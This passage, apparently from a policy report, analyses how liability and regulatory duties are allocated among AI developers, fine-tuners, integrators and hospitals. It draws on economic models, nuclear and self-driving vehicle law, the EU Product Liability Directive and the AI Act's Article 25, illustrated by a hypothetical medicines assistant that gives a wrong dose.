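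The paper proves that some weak minimum backfires in every game of this simple type, as long as both firms receive part of the revenue. The same effect also appeared in its simulations of nearly 50,000 games in which firms choose both safety and performance.

Setting a minimum for the developer as well can remove the problem. In the example, requiring the developer to reach 0.25 returns the product's safety to 0.50. Both firms can even earn more under higher minimums. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms could not achieve this through a simple promise, because the specialist would gain by doing less once its turn came.

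The result depends on the firms fixing their revenue shares before the developer does its work, with no adjustment for how safe the model turns out to be. Under the 0.49 rule, their joint profit drops from 0.375 to about 0.25, so both could gain from a contract that specified the developer's safety level, if the specialist could verify it. In the analysis, the specialist also has no other supplier and can make up for any neglect by the developer if it spends enough. But downstream firms cannot fix some faults in a base model. If a specialist could not meet the minimum at any price, the developer's neglect would leave them both with nothing to sell.

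The finding also does not apply directly to liability. A specialist subject to a minimum can stop improving safety once it meets that minimum, while a firm that pays for harm keeps saving money as it makes the product safer.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer and several competing downstream firms, which bear the cost of accidents and pay the developer fees. In this model, a minimum safety level for the downstream firms never backfires by reducing the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs and their lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too, because Tsoy's developer invests before negotiating its fees and so can charge more for a safer AI model.

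Even so, Tsoy's developer may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its work. Suppose A's tests cost €100,000 and would save each of 100 hospitals €5,000. Together the hospitals would pay for the tests, but each negotiates alone, and none would pay €100,000 for tests that mostly protect the others. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for the developer raises safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

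Neither model uses data from real AI firms, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic risks. Which one fits the medicines assistant better depends on the contract. Laufer and colleagues' warning is more relevant if A sells at a fixed price on standard terms, while Tsoy's result is more relevant if a large customer can reward A for a safer AI model. In both models, regulators can improve safety by giving the developer a duty of its own.

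### Naming one answerable party in advance

Some laws name one liable party in advance, so courts do not have to work out who could have prevented an accident most cheaply. Lawyers call this channelling, and the best-known example is nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for the damage from an accident, and victims cannot sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts.

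The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and countries may cap its liability. Since 2022 the revised Paris Convention has required any cap for an ordinary nuclear plant to be at least €700 million. The United States uses a variation in which suppliers remain legally liable but the operator's cover pays on their behalf. If the damage exceeds one plant's insurance, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, which brings the total available to more than $15 billion.

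Channelling liability to the operator weakens suppliers' incentives to prevent harm. A company whose valve fails owes the victims nothing, even if a better valve would have cost very little. This resembles putting all the liability on D when A could prevent the harm more cheaply. A cap on liability adds the clinic's problem, because the operator has no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit unless it fears for its own plant.

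Defenders of channelling reply that operators can choose suppliers carefully and write quality requirements into contracts. The conventions also let an operator recover from a supplier if their contract expressly allows it. Regulators examine the equipment before a plant runs, and one insurance policy is cheaper than separate policies for every supplier. Defenders also worry that suppliers will refuse to sell without this protection. India's 2010 liability law let operators recover from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor builders largely stayed away.

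These replies are fairly convincing for nuclear plants, where operators employ many engineers and a regulator inspects the parts. They are weaker for a hospital that buys an AI product on standard terms and cannot inspect the model. If the law made D the only answerable party, A would need some other reason to be careful, such as a regulatory duty or D's right of recourse against A.

Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles names a responsible party but leaves suppliers more exposed. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent to carry out its duties, and it will be listed in a public register. A vehicle that travels without anyone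 ready to take over will also need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems on the journey.

These conditions come close to Kolt's two criteria, since the entity must be able to keep the vehicle safe and have sufficient funds. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the money is for software updates over the vehicle's life, for responding to regulators and, if necessary, for penalties and redress orders. An entity might prove its financial means with a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance.

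In mid-2026, no vehicle could yet have such an entity. The part of the Act that creates the role was not in force in June, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of that statement for consultation in June, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules under another part of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services, had already taken effect in May. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the Act to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

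A 2018 law deals with compensation separately. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then recover the money from others who are liable, including the vehicle's producer under product liability law. According to the Department for Transport, the insurer might also recover money from the self-driving entity. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, already covers victims of uninsured drivers, and the government is working with it on a similar arrangement for uninsured self-driving vehicles.

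The victim therefore doesn't have to find out which company wrote the faulty code, and a careless supplier may still have to pay eventually. How much pressure this puts on suppliers depends on what insurers can prove. For instance, they will need to know whether the system or a person was driving when a crash happened. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in Britain, recommended requiring whoever controls a vehicle's data to give insurers what they need to settle claims fairly. The Department for Transport was still discussing with manufacturers and insurers which data to share, and how quickly, when it asked for evidence in December 2025. Some of the data may be commercially sensitive, and A could raise the same objection if D asked for the records behind a wrong dose.

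## The EU Product Liability Directive: several firms liable for one defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive of 1985 and imposes strict liability for defective products. It makes several firms liable for the same defect and lets the injured person choose among them, whereas Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles gives the victim one party to turn to first.

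Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. Article 4 of the new directive includes it by name. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of a European law. According to those in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text before publication, software is a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. The recitals also class software developers as manufacturers, including the "providers" of AI systems under the AI Act. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

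The Directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive stopped covering new products on 9 December, so a product first sold that day would have fallen under neither. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed the gap (European Union, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026, German version). The date of first supply in the EU determines which rules apply, not the date of the injury. If C first sold its assistant in November 2026, the old rules still govern an injury in 2028, unless someone has substantially modified the assistant in the meantime, making it a new product.

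Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), as updated in August 2026, listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws and eight other countries, including Germany, as having published bills. Germany has since adopted its law. The government's February bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), was the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), by Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds his own software, reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. It also reports that Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

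Delay in passing a national law matters because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. Unless Austria backdates its law, an Austrian patient injured by a product first sold after the directive's deadline but before the law takes effect may have to rely on the old rules or claim against the state for the delay.

### Who is liable under Article 8

The table sorts the grounds of liability by the test each one resembles more closely.

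| Who is liable | Condition | Closer test |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a firm that puts its name on the product | The product is defective | Outcome |
| Component manufacturer | Its component made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to it | Both |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Outcome |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Outcome |
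| Firm that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service | The modification was outside the original manufacturer's control | Both |
| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | Nobody can identify a liable firm in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | Capacity |

C is the manufacturer of the medicines assistant, so it is liable for defects in A's and B's models as well as for its own mistakes, even though it could not look inside either model. According to the recitals, a firm that puts its name on a product is liable because doing so gives the impression that it took part in production or assumed responsibility for the product. Honoré would have recognised the second reason as a responsibility the firm chose to take on.

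A component maker is liable only for defects in its own part, which it is usually best placed to correct. Its ability to prevent the harm therefore helps to explain why the law holds it liable, but once a court has found the part defective, the firm must pay damages even if it took every reasonable precaution. There is also good reason to hold the modifier liable, because it has changed the product's risks, but careful work does not excuse it either.

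An importer may be unable to correct the product, but legislators made it liable so that the victim would have someone to sue inside the EU. This works less well for software than for physical goods. A fulfilment service provider, by definition, handles physical goods, so a firm outside the EU that sells by download may have no EU intermediary for the victim to sue instead. If C were in California and sold directly to D, with no importer or representative, the patient might have to sue C there or find a way to enforce a European judgment.

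Distributors have the mildest liability, and it depends the most on capacity, because a reseller that keeps good records can avoid paying by naming the firm that supplied it. The same rule applies to marketplaces, but only if they present a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think it came from them or from a trader under their control. This condition is borrowed from the Digital Services Act.

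### How control extends liability beyond the sale

Article 4(5) defines "manufacturer's control", which makes a manufacturer's capacity relevant under this strict liability regime. A manufacturer has control over a component if it builds the component in, or authorises or agrees to someone else doing so, and the same applies to modifications. It also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another firm. Control determines which parts of the product the manufacturer answers for and for how long, regardless of how careful it was.

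Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a component if it agreed to the component's use, even if it does not understand how the component works. C agreed to the use of B's model, so the model is within C's control even though C could not retrain it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not give consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid one. If hospital D links the assistant to another company's patient records without C's agreement, C is not liable for defects in the records software. But C may still be liable for its own program if that program handles foreseeable kinds of records badly, because a court must consider how other products are likely to affect the program.

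The ability to supply updates matters most after the sale. The manufacturer of a kettle can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the kettle left the factory. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects in software and digital services that the manufacturer still controls, including a lack of updates necessary for safety. Suppose C's assistant is safe when C sells it in January 2027, but A updates its model in March and the model begins to convert micrograms wrongly. C agreed to receive A's updates, so it can't escape liability by proving that the assistant was safe in January. If regulators lower the maximum dose of a drug in June and C never changes its table, the missing update is the defect.

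According to its recitals, the Directive does not require anyone to supply updates. C can stop supporting the assistant, but it may have to pay if someone gets hurt as a result. If C supplies an update and the hospital does not install it, C is not liable for the lack of that update.

A victim must sue within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and the liable firm. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product was first supplied, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If an AI system is modified in this way by an update or continuous learning, the new period runs from the moment of the change.

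A firm may keep control of a model under Article 4(5) after releasing its weights, because the definition depends on whether the firm can supply updates, not on whether it can install them. A test based on capacity, by contrast, can reward the release. Read literally, the definition leaves A in control of a commercial model that thousands of strangers run on their own computers. A would then have a good reason to publish corrected versions, since it would not answer for users who ignored them. Courts have yet to decide whether "ability" extends that far or requires an update channel that reaches the customer.

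### Proving a defect from outside the chain

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what this particular hospital believed. They consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, and any ability the product has to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A warning can't make a defective product safe, so C can't protect itself merely by telling clinicians to verify every dose. It must also allow for foreseeable lapses in concentration.

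Strict liability is less strict here than it sounds, because a court must still find that the product was defective. Suppose the assistant gives one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers, while clinicians working without it make ten such mistakes in the same number. A court could compare the assistant with the clinicians, or with what C's advertising led people to expect. It may also consider better products from rivals, although their existence alone does not prove a defect. If the court asks whether a table of maximum doses would easily have caught the error, it is weighing precautions, as it would in a negligence case. A tenfold overdose that such a table would have caught probably counts as a defect under any of these approaches, but the outcome for subtler mistakes is harder to predict.

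The patient also needs evidence, and the firms hold nearly all of it. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The recitals extend this to documents that the defendant would have to compile for the purpose. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

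This duty to disclose applies to defendants. The Directive leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law, so a patient who sues only C may get C's logs and test results but nothing from A. That is one reason to sue A as well, even if C could pay the whole claim.

Article 10 leaves the patient to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but lightens this burden with several presumptions. A court presumes that the product was defective if:

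- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, which can include a rule on keeping logs; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such an injury. A dose ten times too high, followed by the known symptoms of an overdose, would meet this condition.

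If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, Article 10(4) helps the patient, who then needs to show only that the product was likely to be defective, that the defect was a likely cause, or both. National law often demands a much higher probability. If a country's judges want to be about 90% sure and the patient's experts can get them only to 60%, the patient would ordinarily lose but might now win, although the Directive puts no number on "likely". The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, and the patient need not explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

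Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. C might produce a log showing that the assistant gave the right dose and the nurse misread it.

These rules help the patient most against C. Because C is liable for defects in every component it built in, the patient needs to show only that the assistant was defective, not which firm introduced the defect. To win against A, the patient must connect the injury to a defect in A's model. The patient can therefore have a good claim without knowing what each firm did, as long as C can pay.

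German business groups objected to this part of the reform. DIHK, the umbrella body for the chambers of commerce, argued that Germany's draft rules on evidence were broader than the Directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork. BDI (2026), the federation of German industry, said that the reform tilted a balanced system against industry and risked abusive lawsuits, and asked for a narrow interpretation and stronger protection of trade secrets. The recitals justify the presumptions on the ground that manufacturers know far more about their products than the people they injure. This is convincing for the medicines assistant, since the alternative is to demand proof from the injured person, the only one who has never had access to any part of it. BDI's worry about secrets is also reasonable, but the courts' power to restrict access partly addresses it.

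### Defences for suppliers and modifiers

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Suppose C's program deletes the units from a question, so the model receives "50" instead of "50 micrograms" and guesses milligrams. A and B can argue that C's design caused the defect. If the model receives the units and still converts them wrongly, this defence fails, though A could argue that nobody should build a medicines assistant on a general-purpose model without a separate check on doses. That argument is stronger if A forbids medical uses than if it advertises to hospitals. American law has a comparable rule on component suppliers, which is relevant to the suit against Character.AI and Google.

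B's liability depends on how it obtained the model. If B fine-tuned the model through A's service with A's approval, the change was within A's control, so A cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after it first supplied the model. B may still be liable as the maker of a defective component. If B instead downloaded the weights and changed them outside A's control, B counts as the manufacturer of the modified model if the modification was substantial. Product safety law, which for AI includes the AI Act's test, is the first place to look for what counts as substantial. Where that law sets no test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that its manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter or increase the danger.

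A modifier has a defence under Article 11(1)(g) if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. For example, a garage that replaced a car's engine could use this defence if the defect was in the brakes. The defence is harder to prove for fine-tuning, which can change how a model behaves on subjects that were not in the new training data. B's best evidence would come from putting the same 500 questions about doses to the original model and to its own version. If both make the same mistakes, B's training probably did not cause them.

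The defence for undiscoverable defects, in Article 11(1)(e), applies a strict version of the capacity test. The firm must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the firm itself knew. A and C would struggle to use this defence for a wrong dose, because researchers have long known that language models can produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and testing doses against a reference would reveal many errors. The defence might succeed for a failure triggered only by a bizarre combination of words.

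According to the recitals, the relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes available while the product is under the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a test in 2028 that exposes the failure, a manufacturer that can still update its product may lose the defence from then on. Member states can also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product in the public interest, so two patients with the same injury could get different results in different countries.

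### The patient's claim for €1,000,000

Suppose A, B and C are all in the EU, the new rules apply, and A's model caused the wrong dose by mishandling units. The patient's €1,000,000 consists of medical costs, lost income and any sum that national law allows for pain. The patient can sue C as manufacturer of the assistant and A as manufacturer of a defective component. The patient may also be able to sue B, because its fine-tuned model contained the same fault. Under Article 12, these firms are jointly and severally liable.

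Hospital D is not a manufacturer if it only bought the assistant and used it. It would become one if it built the assistant for its own use, ordered a custom version from a software house, or presented itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on C's product. It would also become one if it substantially modified the assistant outside C's control and then used it on patients. Public funding makes no difference, because the recitals cover products made for a publicly financed service. Januschewsky advises small businesses that using software internally does not make them manufacturers. That advice is sound for software they buy, but a hospital whose IT department builds its own assistant cannot safely rely on it.

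If D is not a manufacturer, the patient may still have a claim against it for negligent treatment or breach of contract, because the Directive does not affect such claims. Under Article 13, C owes the patient the full amount even if D was careless, for example if a nurse skipped a check that would have caught the error. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the award.

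C and A cannot use their contracts against the patient either, because Article 15 prevents a firm from excluding or limiting its liability to the injured person. It also bars member states from capping that liability by law. A's standard terms may cap what it owes C at last year's fees, but that cap does not apply to the patient's claim. Without Article 15, every firm in the chain would write the same kind of clause, and the directive would give injured people little protection.

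The firms' contracts with each other matter again once the patient has been paid. Article 14 lets the firm that paid seek recourse from the others under national law, but it doesn't set each firm's share. Suppose C pays the patient, C's contract with A caps A's liability to C at €40,000, and the national court upholds the cap. The court also allows C to claim more from B than the €100,000 that B owns.

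| Firm | Final loss without a waiver for B | Final loss with a waiver for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| B | €100,000 | €0 |
| C | €860,000 | €960,000 |

The last column depends on Article 12(2). C has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if C waived its claim by contract and the maker was a small firm or microenterprise when it placed the component on the market. Under EU definitions, a small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. B's partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a small subsidiary of a large group would not normally qualify.

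Legislators wanted to protect innovation by small software firms, and they noted that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for its components anyway. The waiver weakens B's incentive to check its data, but that incentive was already limited because B could never have paid much more than €100,000. C can also demand tests from B before signing the waiver. Even with the waiver, the patient can still sue B for the full €1,000,000 and bankrupt it. If A paid the patient, C's waiver does not stop A from claiming a contribution from B.

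Suing A instead of C could reverse the figures in the table. If A's terms require C to cover claims about C's application, as OpenAI's did, A might pass the whole €1,000,000 to C. The patient would receive the same amount, but A, whose model caused the error, would lose nothing. The Directive protects the patient from the contracts in the chain but leaves most of them in force among the firms, which is its main weakness for anyone who wants A to test its unit conversion.

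Recourse can also fail for lack of proof, because the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions apply to claims for the injured person's damage, while recourse follows national law. C may recover nothing from A because it cannot prove, without those rules, what went wrong inside the model. D has a further problem if it compensates the patient first, because Article 14 gives recourse only to firms liable under the Directive. But Article 5 also allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's right by law or contract. D or its insurer would therefore be better off taking over the patient's claim, and might then benefit from the same rules on evidence.

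### Losses and suppliers that the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can be victims under the Directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Property used only for work is not covered, but a laptop used for both work and private life is. The Directive also does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If the assistant told D to order €200,000 worth of the wrong medicine, D would have no claim under the Directive, and neither would a patient whose savings an AI agent spent by mistake.

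That last exclusion matters more as AI agents begin to handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that under the Directive, companies that sell an agent under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries but not for lost funds. It cites JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who gave an AI agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the European politician Brando Benifei also sees gaps since the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn.

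Defenders of the limits can point out that businesses can negotiate terms and insure themselves, and that contract and negligence law still apply. One faulty program can also cause small financial losses to millions of people at once. The recitals give a similar reason for excluding work data, which is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. These are decent reasons not to extend strict liability to every financial loss. They are weaker for a consumer who loses her savings, because she is no better able than the patient to inspect the software or negotiate its terms.

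Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Legislators did not want to discourage research and volunteer work, and volunteers who give code away earn nothing from it to cover the risk. If C builds such software into the medicines assistant, C is liable for its defects and cannot share the loss with anyone upstream under the Directive. C at least chose the component, could test it, and saved the price of a commercial one.

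The exemption is harder to apply to models that big companies release without charge. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, and so might a free release that draws customers to a company's paid services. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption. The recitals also describe open-source licences as letting anyone run, study, change and share the software. Some model licences restrict who may use the model or for what purpose, so they may not meet that description.

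It is also uncertain whether the assistant's answer is a product. According to the recitals, information such as media files and e-books is not. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended horseradish for pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the mistake was in the advice, not in the paper it was printed on.

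A wrong dose is better seen as a different kind of mistake, though C could argue otherwise, because the assistant produces its advice by running rather than just carrying advice that someone else wrote. The recitals bring software within the law precisely because it can cause damage through its execution. If courts accepted C's argument, the Directive would hardly apply to chatbots, even though AI systems are among its examples of software.

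A's hosted model is also hard to classify, because software that customers use through the cloud is a product, but services as such are outside the Directive. *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a scholarly volume on the reform, uses the phrase "service liability by the back door" for the treatment of software. It also asks whether national courts will refer a very large number of questions to the Court of Justice.

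A's model could be a product in its own right, a software component of C's assistant, or a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. C's liability is the same in each case, because C built the model into its assistant. A's liability is slightly less certain if the model is a related service. The definition of "component" includes related services, which suggests that A is liable as a component's manufacturer. But the Directive elsewhere lists "a provider of a related service" separately from manufacturers, and Article 8 makes manufacturers liable without mentioning such providers. A could therefore argue that the patient has no claim against it. The recital on cloud software strongly supports the opposite conclusion, and a court that followed it would treat A as the manufacturer of software that runs on A's own computers.

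## The EU AI Act: duties by role, and when a role changes hands

The Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an injury, while the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, assigns duties by role for testing, documenting and supervising an AI system beforehand. Firms that neglect these duties risk fines. The fines do not go to the patient who received the wrong dose, but a breach of a mandatory safety rule can help the patient prove a defect under the Directive.

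The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. This second group includes many medical devices.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Their start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025.

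### What each role has to do

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the amended Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. People who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity do not count as deployers.

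As the provider of a general-purpose model, A has four duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It must tell firms that plan to build on the model what it can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

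Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but these duties concern very large dangers. *Regulating AI Agents* lists the four risks that every such provider should assess under the EU's voluntary code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Confusing micrograms with milligrams is not that sort of risk, so A's most demanding duties have little to do with the fault that injured the patient.

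The provider of a high-risk system has many more duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements that the provider sometimes carries out itself. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and correct or withdraw it if it does not meet the requirements.

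A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

### Duties that follow control, and duties that follow a name

Article 26 expressly limits two of the deployer's duties to what the deployer controls. The deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. It must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. Article 19 gives providers a matching duty for the logs they control.

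If a nurse at hospital D types in the patient's weight, D controls that input and answers for its quality. D does not if C's program estimates the weight from a photograph. Similarly, C keeps the logs if the assistant runs on C's computers, and D keeps them if it runs on D's.

This is a nearly pure capacity test, and it has a predictable weakness. A may hold the only complete record of what the assistant sent to the model and what came back, but neither article makes A keep that record, because A is neither the provider nor the deployer of the medicines assistant. C has to design the assistant to be able to log events, and if it also wants A's records, it has to negotiate with A for them.

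The definition of a provider, by contrast, does not depend on how well a firm understands what it sells. A company that pays a software house to build a high-risk system and sells it under its own brand has all of a provider's duties, including the design duties, even if it employs no engineers. Similarly, a manufacturer can become the provider of a high-risk AI safety component by selling the product that contains it under its own name. A regulator can read a name on a label, but may need months to find out who controls what. Assigning duties by name also gives the brand owner a reason to choose its software house carefully, which it can do without engineers.

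### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) makes a distributor, importer, deployer or any other party the provider of a high-risk system after any of three events.

| Event | Example | What moves the role |
|---|---|---|
| A party puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market | D relabels C's assistant as its own | The name |
| A party substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | D removes C's check against maximum doses | Control over the design |
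| A party changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk | C turns a general chatbot into a medicines assistant | The choice of purpose |

Under the Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. If C planned in its assessment for monthly updates to the table of maximum doses, those updates are not substantial modifications, however many numbers change. If D deletes the table, D becomes the provider, because C did not plan for this change and it affects accuracy.

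C's customers are therefore more likely to become providers by accident if C anticipated few changes in its initial assessment, which they may never have seen.

After any of the three events, Article 25(2) releases the first provider from its role for "that specific AI system". C remains the provider of the copies that other hospitals use. The release makes sense when D has removed the dose check, because C can't answer for a design it didn't choose. It makes less sense when D has only changed the label, because D takes on the provider's duties while C still has the code, the test results and the engineers. In that case the Act lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract, so a hospital that wants its own branding should ask C to keep them.

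### What the first provider and the suppliers owe

The released provider still has to help its successor. The 2024 text already required it to cooperate closely and to give the new provider the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The European Union's amending regulation spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system meets the provider's requirements;
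- information about known limitations and failure modes; and
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Information about failure modes is probably the most valuable of these for preventing a wrong dose. If A has found that its system misreads abbreviated units in one question out of 2,000, A can explain this to C in a paragraph, whereas C could run thousands of tests and still not notice the pattern.

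Article 25(4) covers suppliers more generally. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify in a written agreement what information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The words "AI model" are new and reflect a change during the negotiations. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported at the time that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and to allow penalties for breaches.

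The amendment makes breaches of the duties in Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. If A had a turnover of €10 billion, it would face a fine of up to €300 million, while C, with €8 million, would face up to €240,000. Neither can be fined for these breaches yet, because Article 25 does not apply until the rest of the high-risk rules do.

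Written agreements suit a chain in which each firm knows its suppliers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes several chains that don't fit this pattern. A firm that reaches a model through a cloud company has a contract with that company but perhaps none with the model's developer. An intermediate firm, such as Microsoft when it offers its Copilot assistant built on OpenAI's model, may itself lack full information. An AI agent may choose a web search service while it is running, and the search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Article 25(4) exempts tools released under a free and open-source licence, other than general-purpose models, but search services that cost nothing to use are seldom open-source.

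The new fines may not apply to such suppliers either. They cover the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only runs a search service or sells a database is none of these. The Act relies mainly on contracts to govern the makers of tools that AI agents use. The AI Office may issue voluntary model terms for these contracts, but *Regulating AI Agents* expresses doubt that they will produce the cooperation needed.

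### Declining responsibility by ruling out high-risk use

Under Article 25(2), a first provider does not have to cooperate with its successor if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 wording expressly exempted such a provider only from handing over documentation. Legislators have since added an express exemption from cooperating and made the duty itself more exact.

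Suppose A sells a general chatbot under terms that forbid customers to adapt it for any high-risk purpose, and C turns it into a medicines assistant anyway. C is now the provider and has to show an assessor that the doses are accurate. A has test results that would help and knows about the trouble with abbreviated units, but because of the clause it does not have to share either. A is as able to help as it would be without the clause, so the exception is hard to defend on the capacity test.

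There is still a respectable case for it. A did not choose the medical use and may have ruled it out because it thought the system unsafe for medicine. Forcing A to support that use would reward the customer that ignored the warning. A clear exclusion also lets careful integrators find another supplier before they spend money on development. Schnurr adds a general economic argument that suppliers who find information duties uncertain or excessive may withhold their products from high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do much good. He also does not want high-risk duties to become general requirements for everyone who supplies AI inputs. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would have to share the information, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

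The exception also applies only if the disclaimer matches the way the provider markets its system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. If A's terms forbid medical use but its website shows a pharmacist using the system to check doses, A may itself be the provider of a high-risk system.

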